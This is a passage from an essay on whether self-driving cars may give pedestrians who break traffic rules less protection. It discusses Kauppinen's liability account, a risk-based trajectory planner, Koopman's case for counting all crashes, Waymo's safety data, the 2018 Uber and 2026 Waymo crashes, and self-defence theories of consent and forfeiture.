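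The students in Reckless do not fit McMahan's account neatly, because they threaten nobody. The truck is the threat, and the students are at fault for forcing its driver to choose. Kauppinen covers their case with an idea he finds in several writers on self-defence, that it is unfair to shift the burden of one person's risky choice onto an innocent third party.

That idea resembles luck egalitarianism, the view that people should bear the results of their choices but not of circumstances they did not choose. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which does not result from such a gamble. Being hit by the truck would be bad option luck for the students and bad brute luck for Sven.

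One objection is that walking on a footpath is also a gamble, since cars sometimes leave the road. Kauppinen replies that nothing is free of risk, and that meteors sometimes hit houses. He treats the footpath as safe enough that any accident there is brute luck. The distinction between a gamble and brute luck is harder to apply to a pedestrian who crosses on green knowing that some drivers run red lights. Kauppinen gives no threshold at which such a risk stops being negligible.

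He also bases a defence on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Someone who had a real opportunity to avoid a danger has a weaker complaint about bearing it than someone who had none. This is a good reason to protect Sven, because protecting the students would endanger him.

### When nobody has to be hurt

Kauppinen's principle covers only accidents that are already inevitable, so it doesn't permit a car to hit a pedestrian it could easily avoid. If a pedestrian crosses on red 40 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on a clear road, the car can brake hard and stop with 12 m to spare. Nobody has to be seriously injured, so there is no unavoidable risk of serious injury to shift onto the pedestrian, who is therefore not liable under Kauppinen's definition. The same is true at 25 m if the car can steer round the pedestrian through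 an empty lane.

A passenger's discomfort in a hard stop is not a strong enough claim to outweigh a pedestrian's broken leg, let alone a death, even if the pedestrian made the stop necessary. Kauppinen would have an innocent woman lose a finger to save the life of a slightly liable driver, so he can hardly excuse a passenger from a jolt that would save a pedestrian's life. Someone could still argue that rule-breakers forfeit even protection that asks almost nothing of others, but they would need a different principle.

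The operator also can't rely on an emergency that its own settings created. If the car brakes gently for the first second or two, an avoidable collision may become inevitable. By Kauppinen's own conditions, the company that chose the gentle setting shares responsibility for the situation, because it could have known the risk, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily.

Sometimes the person in danger is not the one who broke the rules. If a supplier breaches its contract by storing solvent next to a heater, the warehouse workers may have had no say in this and not known the risk. They would not be liable even if a fire were inevitable. An AI purchasing agent that learned of the danger could not treat the supplier's breach as a reason to give the workers less protection.

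### The person inside the car

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the car's user. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good condition, but a freak failure sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine, and either would probably kill someone. Jerry chose to travel by car, knowing that cars occasionally endanger people, while Janey did nothing that foreseeably involved traffic. Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default direct more of the risk towards Jerry.

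Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would reply that Jerry did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen agrees that this protects Jerry from blame, but not from liability. He compares users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do even when they don't direct every action.

A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself, because many philosophers think morality cannot demand that people die for strangers. Kauppinen leaves that question open. The programmer, however, is a third party with no special duty to either person, and Jerry, as the user, has to accept only a minute chance of dying in a rare accident, not the almost certain death the driver would face. For the same reason, Kauppinen would not let users choose a setting that guarantees their own survival at other people's expense.

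Kauppinen suggests that because Jerry's liability is low, the car could choose at random, perhaps with a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering Janey. A lottery reflects the small difference in their liability better than always endangering Jerry, but it would be hard to explain to Janey's family why a random choice had put her in danger.

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, reaches a related but weaker conclusion, mainly about the occupants of other vehicles. Self-driving cars will probably belong mostly to wealthier people at first. Berkey argues that if these cars always favour their occupants, they will push the remaining dangers of the road onto people who can't afford one. Berkey's argument is a reason not to favour the user, whereas Kauppinen thinks the user should bear more of the risk than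 an innocent outsider.

A pedestrian who recklessly crosses on red is not an innocent outsider in Kauppinen's sense. In an unavoidable crash, both the pedestrian and the user would be liable, the pedestrian probably more so. Since Kauppinen wants the distribution of risk to reflect degrees of liability, the user might still have to accept some risk to reduce the pedestrian's.

### The German rule on people who are not involved

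Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, took a similar position. Its ninth rule states that parties involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The rule also bans distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents, and it bans offsetting victims against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

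The commission differed from Kauppinen about the user. It thought nobody should have to sacrifice their life for others just because they were using a car, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It did not explain how to reconcile this with the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people in cases like that of Jerry and Janey, where one or the other must be hit.

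It also did not define involvement precisely. Hübner and White defend a similar distinction in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) and describe two possible meanings. On the first, people are uninvolved if the car would harm them only by changing course. On the second, they are uninvolved if they could legitimately expect to be safe where they were, did not choose to enter traffic, and perhaps don't benefit from self-driving cars. Carelessness or ignoring a warning can also weaken a person's claim.

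Both meanings protect Sven on the footpath and Ned, whom Kauppinen would endanger. Under the second meaning, though, the marathon runners may count as uninvolved too, since they had good reason to believe the road was closed. The second meaning could also class pedestrians as involved whether they cross on green or on red, because both have entered traffic. The German rule is therefore a poor basis for giving rule-breakers less protection. Its main use is to stop a car from bringing new people into a crash.

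Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted only part of the commission's position. It bans weighing lives by personal characteristics but does not repeat the commission's wording on non-involved parties. A 2022 decree instead forbids cars from ranking their occupants' lives above those of other road users or uninvolved third parties.

### Fault in a trajectory planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites Kauppinen and represents responsibility as a number. Its planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or gender.

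The planner first sorts the paths by validity. It allows a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no better kind is available. Among the best available paths, it picks the one with the lowest cost. The risk part of this cost combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. The responsibility term reduces the weight of some people's risks in the average.

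To decide whose risk to reduce, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, the area they could physically and legally reach at each moment. For a pedestrian waiting at a red signal, this area ends at the kerb. A collision predicted in the road would be outside that area, so the planner would assign the pedestrian a responsibility value *r* between 0 and 1. If the signal were green, the area would include the crossing, and the planner would assign the pedestrian no responsibility for breaking a rule.

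Responsibility can also come from other sources. Motorised road users get a small responsibility value however well they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. A driver who could hit the car in front also gets one, because the driver behind is normally the one who can prevent that collision.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation, gives a corrected formula. With *n* road users, risks *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, and a weight *w*, the average and the responsibility term together come to

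*(w/n) × [(1 − r₁)R₁ + (1 − r₂)R₂ + …]*

A pedestrian with *r* = 0.5 therefore counts half as much as usual in this part of the cost, but still counts fully towards inequality and the worst harm. Geisslinger keeps *r* below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out of the sum or gets a negative weight. A negative weight would make the car try to hit people as a punishment. The formula printed in 2022 allowed negative weights because it divided the risks by *n* but not the amount it subtracted. With four road users and *r* = 0.5, the weight would have been 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

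Reckless shows how the discount differs from Kauppinen's principle. If the truck would endanger each person equally, and the planner considered only this part of the cost, the three students would count as 3(1 − *r*) and Sven as 1. The planner would spare Sven only if *r* exceeded two-thirds. Kauppinen's duty protects Sven even if the students are much less responsible than that, unless another consideration overrides it.

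The planner also goes further than Kauppinen, because its discount applies before an accident is inevitable. When there are valid paths, it adds the cost of risk to the costs of discomfort and delay. Suppose a firm stop would reduce a pedestrian's risk from 0.004 to 0.001, both within the acceptable limit, and would add 0.001 to the cost of discomfort. With two road users and *w* = 1, the firm stop lowers the average risk by 0.0015, which outweighs the added discomfort. If the pedestrian has *r* = 0.5, the benefit falls to 0.00075, which does not, so the car brakes gently. This example leaves out the other risk terms, but it shows how a rule-breaker could get less protection for the sake of a passenger's comfort.

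The limit on acceptable risk would prevent the worst results if regulators set it low enough. A path that was almost certain to hit the pedestrian at 40 m would exceed the limit, so the planner would choose a harder stop. Switching off the responsibility term whenever a valid path exists would be simpler and closer to Kauppinen's principle.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. In the simulated collisions, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car.

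These results don't show whether counting fault is a good idea, because the researchers left the responsibility term out of the simulations. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. In his dissertation, Geisslinger still did not evaluate the term or set values for different violations, though he suggests that failing to signal should count for less than running a red light.

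Later papers address other parts of the calculation. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes a planner that chooses the path with the lowest weighted risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners usually calculate risk only from the car's perspective or assume that the risk is the same for everyone. Its planner can switch between road users' perspectives, and the risks generally differ. A discount for fault would multiply any error in the original risk estimate.

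### What a machine can know about fault

A reachable set shows that somebody is somewhere the rules forbid, but not why. The planner could therefore give the students and the marathon runners the same *r*, although Kauppinen's view depends on treating them differently. Kauppinen accepts the problem. He thinks people are fairly good at telling recklessness from bad luck, but that cars of the near future could not do it in real time.

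When he wrote, test cars still sometimes misread traffic lights. A car could now plausibly recognise a race number and look up the marathon's course, but it might not see the misleading sign, or an attacker round the corner. Geisslinger describes a similar problem between vehicles. A driver who swerves to avoid a car outside the automated vehicle's sensor range may appear at fault even though they reacted properly.

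Geisslinger and colleagues reply that engineers should make a start even though no algorithm will have perfect information. That is a fair defence of estimating risk, because a car has to predict collisions, but a weaker defence of estimating blame, because a planner can work without assigning blame. Kauppinen considers having humans take over where there are many pedestrians, but admits that this would probably cause more accidents overall. He would also accept some unjust outcomes if they were rare and self-driving cars saved enough lives.

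A small child who runs into the road may not be in a position to know the danger, so Kauppinen's account gives the child full protection, but a planner that considers only reachable sets does not. Engineers could exempt anyone who looks like a child, but the German commission's ninth rule forbids distinctions by age or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. A planner that gives less protection to people at fault must then either treat blameless children as culpable or use the characteristics that the rule excludes. Traffic codes avoid this problem by requiring due care toward everyone and extra precautions around children and obviously confused people.

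Another objection is that death is far out of proportion to crossing on red. Kauppinen answers that liability is not punishment. In Reckless somebody will probably die whatever Ricky does, so the choice depends on who has the stronger claim to be spared, and that is Sven. The answer is less convincing when the harms are unequal. If swerving would only bruise Sven, Ricky should surely swerve, and Kauppinen's remarks about sharing harm suggest he would agree. He doesn't say how many reckless people would have to be in danger before their numbers outweighed one innocent person's claim.

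The rules may also be a poor guide to fault. In several American cities, police have given Black pedestrians a disproportionate share of jaywalking tickets. A planner that applied the same reachable set to everyone would not copy an officer's choice of whom to stop, but it could reintroduce bias if engineers used police records to rate how serious each violation was. Even a uniform rule is harder on people who live where crossings are far apart. Some of them may have no reasonable alternative to crossing illegally. Kauppinen would not hold those people responsible, but the car cannot identify them.

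## The view that safety should be judged by harm, whoever was at fault

A planner that counts every injury equally doesn't have to estimate who is at fault. People can judge a car's safety record the same way. Phil Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost thirty years. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he argues that if the public gets only one measure of a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi), it should be deaths per mile, including deaths in crashes that somebody else caused.

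Counting injuries equally in a safety record is different from counting them equally in an emergency. In Kauppinen's case of three reckless students and a man on a footpath, a car that only minimised injuries would steer at the man. Koopman's argument doesn't require this. He thinks a safe car has to satisfy several constraints, and that robotaxis should not often drive negligently even if total harm goes down. A company could forbid its cars to steer at bystanders and still report every injury.

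### A car that is never to blame

Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do. Human drivers behind it are used to how people brake, so they run into it. Every crash is the other driver's fault, yet the robotaxi has twice as many crashes as a human-driven car.

The table gives invented crash rates per million miles for his example. It adds a defensive car that is also never at fault but avoids many of the crashes other people would have caused.

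| Car | Own fault | Someone else's fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Oddly braking robotaxi | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defensive robotaxi | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both robotaxis get a perfect score on a measure that counts only at-fault crashes, even though over ten million miles the first would be in 80 crashes and the second in 10. Koopman asks whether anyone would want to ride in a car that doubled their chance of injury, as long as other drivers were always to blame.

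The first robotaxi's problem is that it brakes when it doesn't need to, so the example doesn't support braking gently when a pedestrian steps out. A total count captures both unnecessary and insufficient braking, because the first will cause more rear-end crashes and the second will cause more collisions with pedestrians.

Koopman worries mainly about incentives. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, agrees that responding well to conflicts other people start is important to safety, but companies tend to improve what they measure. Suppose a team has time either to fix a bug that causes five crashes a year or to teach its cars to avoid fifty crashes that other people would cause. If the company reports only at-fault crashes, fixing the bug will do more for its published record. Koopman accepts that one careful company might work on both, but he doubts that competitors struggling to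 catch up would. He also warns that machine learning could make cars better at avoiding blame without reducing harm.

### Who decides whose fault it was

A robotaxi's sensors record a crash in detail, so in principle the company can work out who caused it. Koopman thinks companies have too much reason to blame others. After two of one company's robotaxis hit the same vehicle during a single tow, the company blamed the tow truck for carrying it "improperly", and later issued a recall to fix the problem. In another crash, a robotaxi turned in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The robotaxi's operator assigned most of the fault to the speeding driver. That may have been correct, but the turn was still a bad decision.

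Courts are more independent but may take years. Companies can settle claims without admitting fault, and a pedestrian with moderate injuries may struggle to find a lawyer because little money is at stake. Because compensation rules differ between states, the number of successful claims would also depend partly on where a company's cars operate.

It is usually much easier to establish that someone was hurt than whose fault it was. A count without blame still needs a rule for crashes that involve several vehicles, because otherwise the same death would appear in several records. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles involved. When Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, one with three vehicles and one with seven. Its share was

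1/3 + 1/7 ≈ 0.47 deaths

An average human driver has about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Koopman calculates a 63 per cent chance that such a driver would have had at least one over that distance, and concludes that Waymo's 0.47 is roughly comparable. But he is comparing a probability with a number of deaths. A better comparison for the 0.47 is the expected number of fatal crashes, which at his rate is one. On that basis Waymo's record was about twice as good as the average driver's. Koopman is right that there were too few data for much confidence, since one more death in a crash involving only a Waymo would have tripled the total.

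### What fault can still show

Supporters of counting fault say it is unfair to mark a company down because someone drove into its car at a red light. Comparing the company's record with that of human drivers removes some of this unfairness, because the human figures also include crashes in which someone hit a careful driver. But if a company's cars spend more time in places where other people drive badly, its record will still look worse for reasons it can't control.

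Looking at fault might also help predict what would happen if every car drove like a robotaxi. If every crash were at least one driver's fault, there would be no crashes on a road where no driver was ever at fault. The car that brakes oddly might then be harmless, because the car behind would always leave enough room. Mobileye's RSS model supports a similar conclusion.

Koopman replies that some crashes are nobody's fault, and that robotaxis will share the road with human drivers for at least another decade. Cars from different manufacturers might also behave in incompatible ways. Even with no human drivers left, some pedestrians would still cross on red, and cars that are never at fault could go on hitting them.

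His solution is to report both at-fault crashes and total crashes. If both fell, the roads would be safer, but if at-fault crashes fell while the total stayed the same, robotaxis would only have shifted blame to human drivers. He wants an independent and open way to assign fault before anyone relies on the at-fault count. That method would also have to handle pending cases, settlements and shared fault, and reward cars for driving defensively.

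### Robotaxi crashes with and without a fault filter

Waymo's main safety figures include crashes that other people caused. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

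Waymo made these calculations itself, but it based them on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The figures for human drivers come from police records, and Waymo raises those for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported.

Insurance claims are a rough measure of fault, because an insurer generally pays other people's claims only when its customer is legally responsible. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) cites an analysis by Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. The analysis found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human-driven vehicles.

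For every 100 injury crashes or claims that human drivers would have had, Waymo therefore had about 18 counting all of them, and 8 leaving out those that were someone else's fault. Leaving those out would make Waymo look better if other people caused most of its remaining crashes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures cover different periods and use different human records. Waymo did much better than human drivers on both measures, so its safety advantage does not depend on leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault.

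Waymo's improvement on human drivers varies by type of crash. In its data up to December 2025, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the human benchmark. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 44 per cent below it, at 57 against an expected 102, the smallest reduction of any type. They made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but less than a sixth of the human total.

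The published totals do not show which vehicle was behind or whether the one in front braked oddly. They differ greatly from Koopman's example, since even rear-end crashes became less common. But if human drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars in most of these crashes, counting only the crashes that were Waymo's fault would hide the type with the most room for improvement.

The same data suggest that the cars protect pedestrians who break the rules. Waymo had 5 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 66. Waymo does not report how many of the pedestrians were breaking a rule. Suppose a third of the 66 expected crashes, or 22, would have involved a rule-breaker. Even if all 5 actual crashes involved one, the cars would have avoided 17 of the 22.

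### Making motorists pay regardless of fault

Some countries make motorists pay for most injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, whoever was at fault. Under France's Badinter law of 1985, a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a motor vehicle recovers the full cost of their injuries unless their own "inexcusable" fault was the sole cause of the accident. French courts reserve that term for deliberate and exceptionally serious conduct that exposes someone to an obvious danger for no good reason, so ordinary jaywalking does not normally qualify. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled recover even after inexcusable fault, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

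Similarly, under Dutch law, a motorist who injures a pedestrian or cyclist must generally pay for the whole loss if the victim is under 14 and at least half if the victim is older, even when the victim was at fault. The exception is when the victim acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

These laws could give a robotaxi company a financial reason to protect careless people. Suppose better software would prevent ten pedestrian injuries a year, each costing $100,000, and each pedestrian would be 60 per cent at fault. The company would save nothing in damages where any fault bars a claim, $400,000 under pure comparative negligence, and $1 million under the French rule. Software that cost $600,000 a year would pay for itself only under the French rule.

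Ordinary motorists feel less of this pressure because their insurers pay. Koopman similarly argues that robotaxi companies might accept higher premiums as long as the business remained profitable.

It is unclear whether the laws have changed how people drive or reduced injuries. A reader's comment under Koopman's article says that such rules led to significantly fewer crashes in several European countries, but it cites no study. There appears to be no good evidence that separates the effect of the laws from that of other changes. French road deaths had already been falling for more than a decade by 1985, after the country introduced speed limits and seat-belt rules, and the Netherlands has built many separate cycle paths. The laws may still be a fair way to share the cost of injuries.

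### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away, and signs told pedestrians to use it. Arizona law required her to give way to vehicles, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian.

Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The philosopher Patrick Lin replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Who's at Fault in Uber's Fatal Collision?* that a car with the right of way still can't run over whatever is in front of it.

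The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
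| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | It switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
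| 1.2 | 43.2 | It predicted a collision with a bicycle, could no longer steer round it, and held back braking for a second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have predicted a crossing from the movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

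The car had plenty of time to stop. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay stops in about 49 m, and Herzberg was about 107 m away when the radar detected her. The car could still have stopped if it had begun to respond about 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

Uber's emergency rules made the late response worse. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so the software waited for a second whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond its limits. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision afterwards, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Full braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need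 to build up force.

The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency's rules keep it from assigning blame, and it could recognise that Herzberg's crossing contributed to her death and still keep examining the car.

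Uber's most important failures of care came before Herzberg stepped into the road. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely, so Uber had good reason to design its software for them. Shortly after the crash, Templeton (2018) argued in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* that even a basic car should stop for someone crossing several open lanes, although no car can avoid everyone who leaps into its lane. In the discussion below the article, Templeton added that a sign forbidding people to cross usually means that people keep crossing there. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in a day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

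Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made the two systems work together and changed its software to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might jaywalk. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

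Uber's crash record did not reveal the flaw in how its software treated people outside crosswalks. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so counting only crashes where the Uber car was at fault would probably have excluded most of the record. The full count would not have revealed the flaw either, because none of the cars had yet hit a pedestrian. Someone had to examine how the software handled such pedestrians, which Uber could have done before it put the cars on the road.

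### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away empty at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl ran across the street from behind a large SUV, and the car hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, described the SUV as double-parked. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran between it and the SUV in front.

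Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, its car responded very well once the girl was in the road.

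That comparison doesn't address whether the car should have been travelling at 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful human driver might have slowed down on seeing them, though a typical one might have been going faster than the Waymo. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointed out that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people.

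The car was well within the limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. But a small change in speed could have made a large difference. A car that brakes at a given rate over a given distance loses a fixed amount from the square of its speed. Using Waymo's figures, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in the same distance is

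√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped before it reached the girl. This estimate is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate and she was moving.

By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding. Whatever they decide, a company that left the crash out of its record because the girl ran into the road would miss a useful lesson about driving near schools. Slowing from 17 mph to 15 mph adds less than two seconds to a 100 m stretch.

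## Whether breaking a rule forfeits protection that would cost little

Kauppinen's account of liability covers only unavoidable accidents, so it can't show that a car may brake gently because the pedestrian crossed on red. The obvious alternatives are to argue that the pedestrian consented to the risk or forfeited a right to protection, or that responsibility for the injury passed to the pedestrian.

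### Consent

"They knew the risk" is a natural thing to say about someone who steps out in front of a car. As an argument for letting the car hit them, it has three premises:

1. The pedestrian freely stepped into the road, knowing that a car might hit them.
2. Someone who freely runs a known risk consents to the harm it may bring.
3. Letting people suffer a harm they consented to does not wrong them.

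The first premise is false of many rule-breakers. Scanlon notes in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* that coercion, missing information and false beliefs can make a choice involuntary in the sense that matters here. So the premise doesn't apply to someone fleeing an attacker, marathon runners misled by a sign, or most small children, but it does apply to an alert adult who crosses on red to catch a bus.

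The second premise fails even for that adult. In Scanlon's example of a choice that looks most like consent, a climber signs a waiver telling somebody that he accepts certain risks. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb makes no agreement with anyone. Choosing a risk also differs from choosing the injury. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, imagines a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet to feel the wind in his hair, crashes and falls into a coma. He chose to go without a helmet for a while, not to injure his head, and with a little luck he would have been unharmed.

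It is also unclear which risk the pedestrian accepted. Someone who crosses 40 m in front of a car may accept the risk that the driver is looking the other way without accepting the risk of being hit by a driver who has seen them and could easily stop. The size of the second risk depends on the company's braking limit, so the company can't justify the limit by saying that the pedestrian took the risk.

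The third premise is also too broad. If the climber who signed the waiver is hanging from a fraying rope, his guide still owes him help and must throw him the spare rope, even though he may have given up a claim to compensation.

Choice can matter without amounting to consent. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) observes that whether an outcome resulted from someone's choice can make a crucial difference, and he explains this by the value people place on having the opportunity to choose. Kauppinen uses the same idea to defend his own principle. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve adapts Scanlon's example of officials who must move hazardous material to a safe place. Someone who had ample warning and a real chance to keep away may have no complaint if the move harms them.

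This is a better argument than the one from consent, because a red signal is a warning and a pedestrian can usually wait. But the officials are not at fault partly because they did what they reasonably could. If they saw someone wandering towards an open container and could stop them with a shout, last week's notices would not excuse keeping quiet. Voorhoeve adds that the value of an opportunity depends on how well placed a person is to use it, given how they tend to choose. A red signal gives an attentive adult an excellent chance of staying safe, but helps someone who is very drunk much less.

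### Forfeiture

A defender of gentle braking could drop consent and say that wrongdoing costs people their rights whether they agree or not:

1. Someone who wrongly creates a danger loses the right not to suffer harm from it.
2. The pedestrian wrongly created a danger by crossing on red.
3. Letting people suffer a harm they have no right against does not wrong them.

Most philosophical work on how people lose rights is about the ethics of self-defence. Attackers are a hard test for the first premise, because they have a far weaker claim to protection than jaywalkers. Yet a victim who can stop a lethal attack by breaking the attacker's arm may not kill him instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains. This limit is called necessity, and philosophers have long disagreed about why it holds.

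Two cases illustrate the disagreement. In one, Gunman chases Victim to the edge of a cliff. Victim can shoot him or use a hidden parachute to jump to safety at little risk. In the other, Adversary has already given Victim a fatal dose of poison with no antidote, so killing Adversary would save nobody. McMahan treats necessity as part of liability itself. On his view, neither attacker is liable to harm, because harming Gunman is unnecessary and harming Adversary is pointless.

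McMahan's opponents think liability depends on what the attackers have done, whatever options the victim has. On the standard version of this view, both attackers have lost their right not to be harmed, so shooting Gunman may still be wrong, but it doesn't wrong him. It is hard to accept that an attacker isn't wronged when he has made an honest mistake, such as taking an innocent visitor for a murderer, and the visitor could step aside. McMahan's view has a different difficulty. If Gunman isn't liable, it seems permissible for him to shoot back when Victim draws a gun instead of jumping.

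Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong proposed a compromise in 2012. People responsible for an unjust threat lose their ordinary right against harm, but they keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could avoid inflicting with little sacrifice. This right rests on urgent human needs, and nobody can forfeit it. Gunman is therefore only partly liable, and Victim wrongs him by shooting when jumping would be enough to escape.

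Under both theories, a car on a clear road should not brake gently and hit a jaywalker when it could have stopped hard. For McMahan, the pedestrian isn't liable to be hit, because hitting them averts no threat to anyone. For Firth and Quong, a hard stop is so small a burden that the humanitarian right applies, whatever other rights the pedestrian has lost. Even someone who thinks that needless harm doesn't wrong a liable person can agree that the car should have stopped. The first premise is therefore false as it stands. Even an attacker who loses protection against the force needed to stop the attack can keep it against other harms, and the jaywalker hasn't attacked anybody.

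Critics have questioned the humanitarian right. *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, a reply to their paper, calls their distinction between the two kinds of right spurious. Quong's later version treats sparing an attacker as a way of rescuing him. Fabre (2021) argues in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force* that this is contradictory, because the attacker would lose the right not to be killed and also keep it as a right to be rescued.

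In *Rescue and Necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) think that Quong's theory protects attackers too little. In one of their cases, Albert is trying to sever Betty's arm while a runaway trolley heads for her legs. She can stop him by severing his finger, which leaves her legs in danger, or by pressing a button that severs his arm and separately moves her out of the trolley's way. Joseph and Pummer think she may not press the button, although she would be free to save her own legs rather than his arm if both needed rescuing. If they are right, even attackers keep a right against extra harm that is stronger than a right to be rescued.

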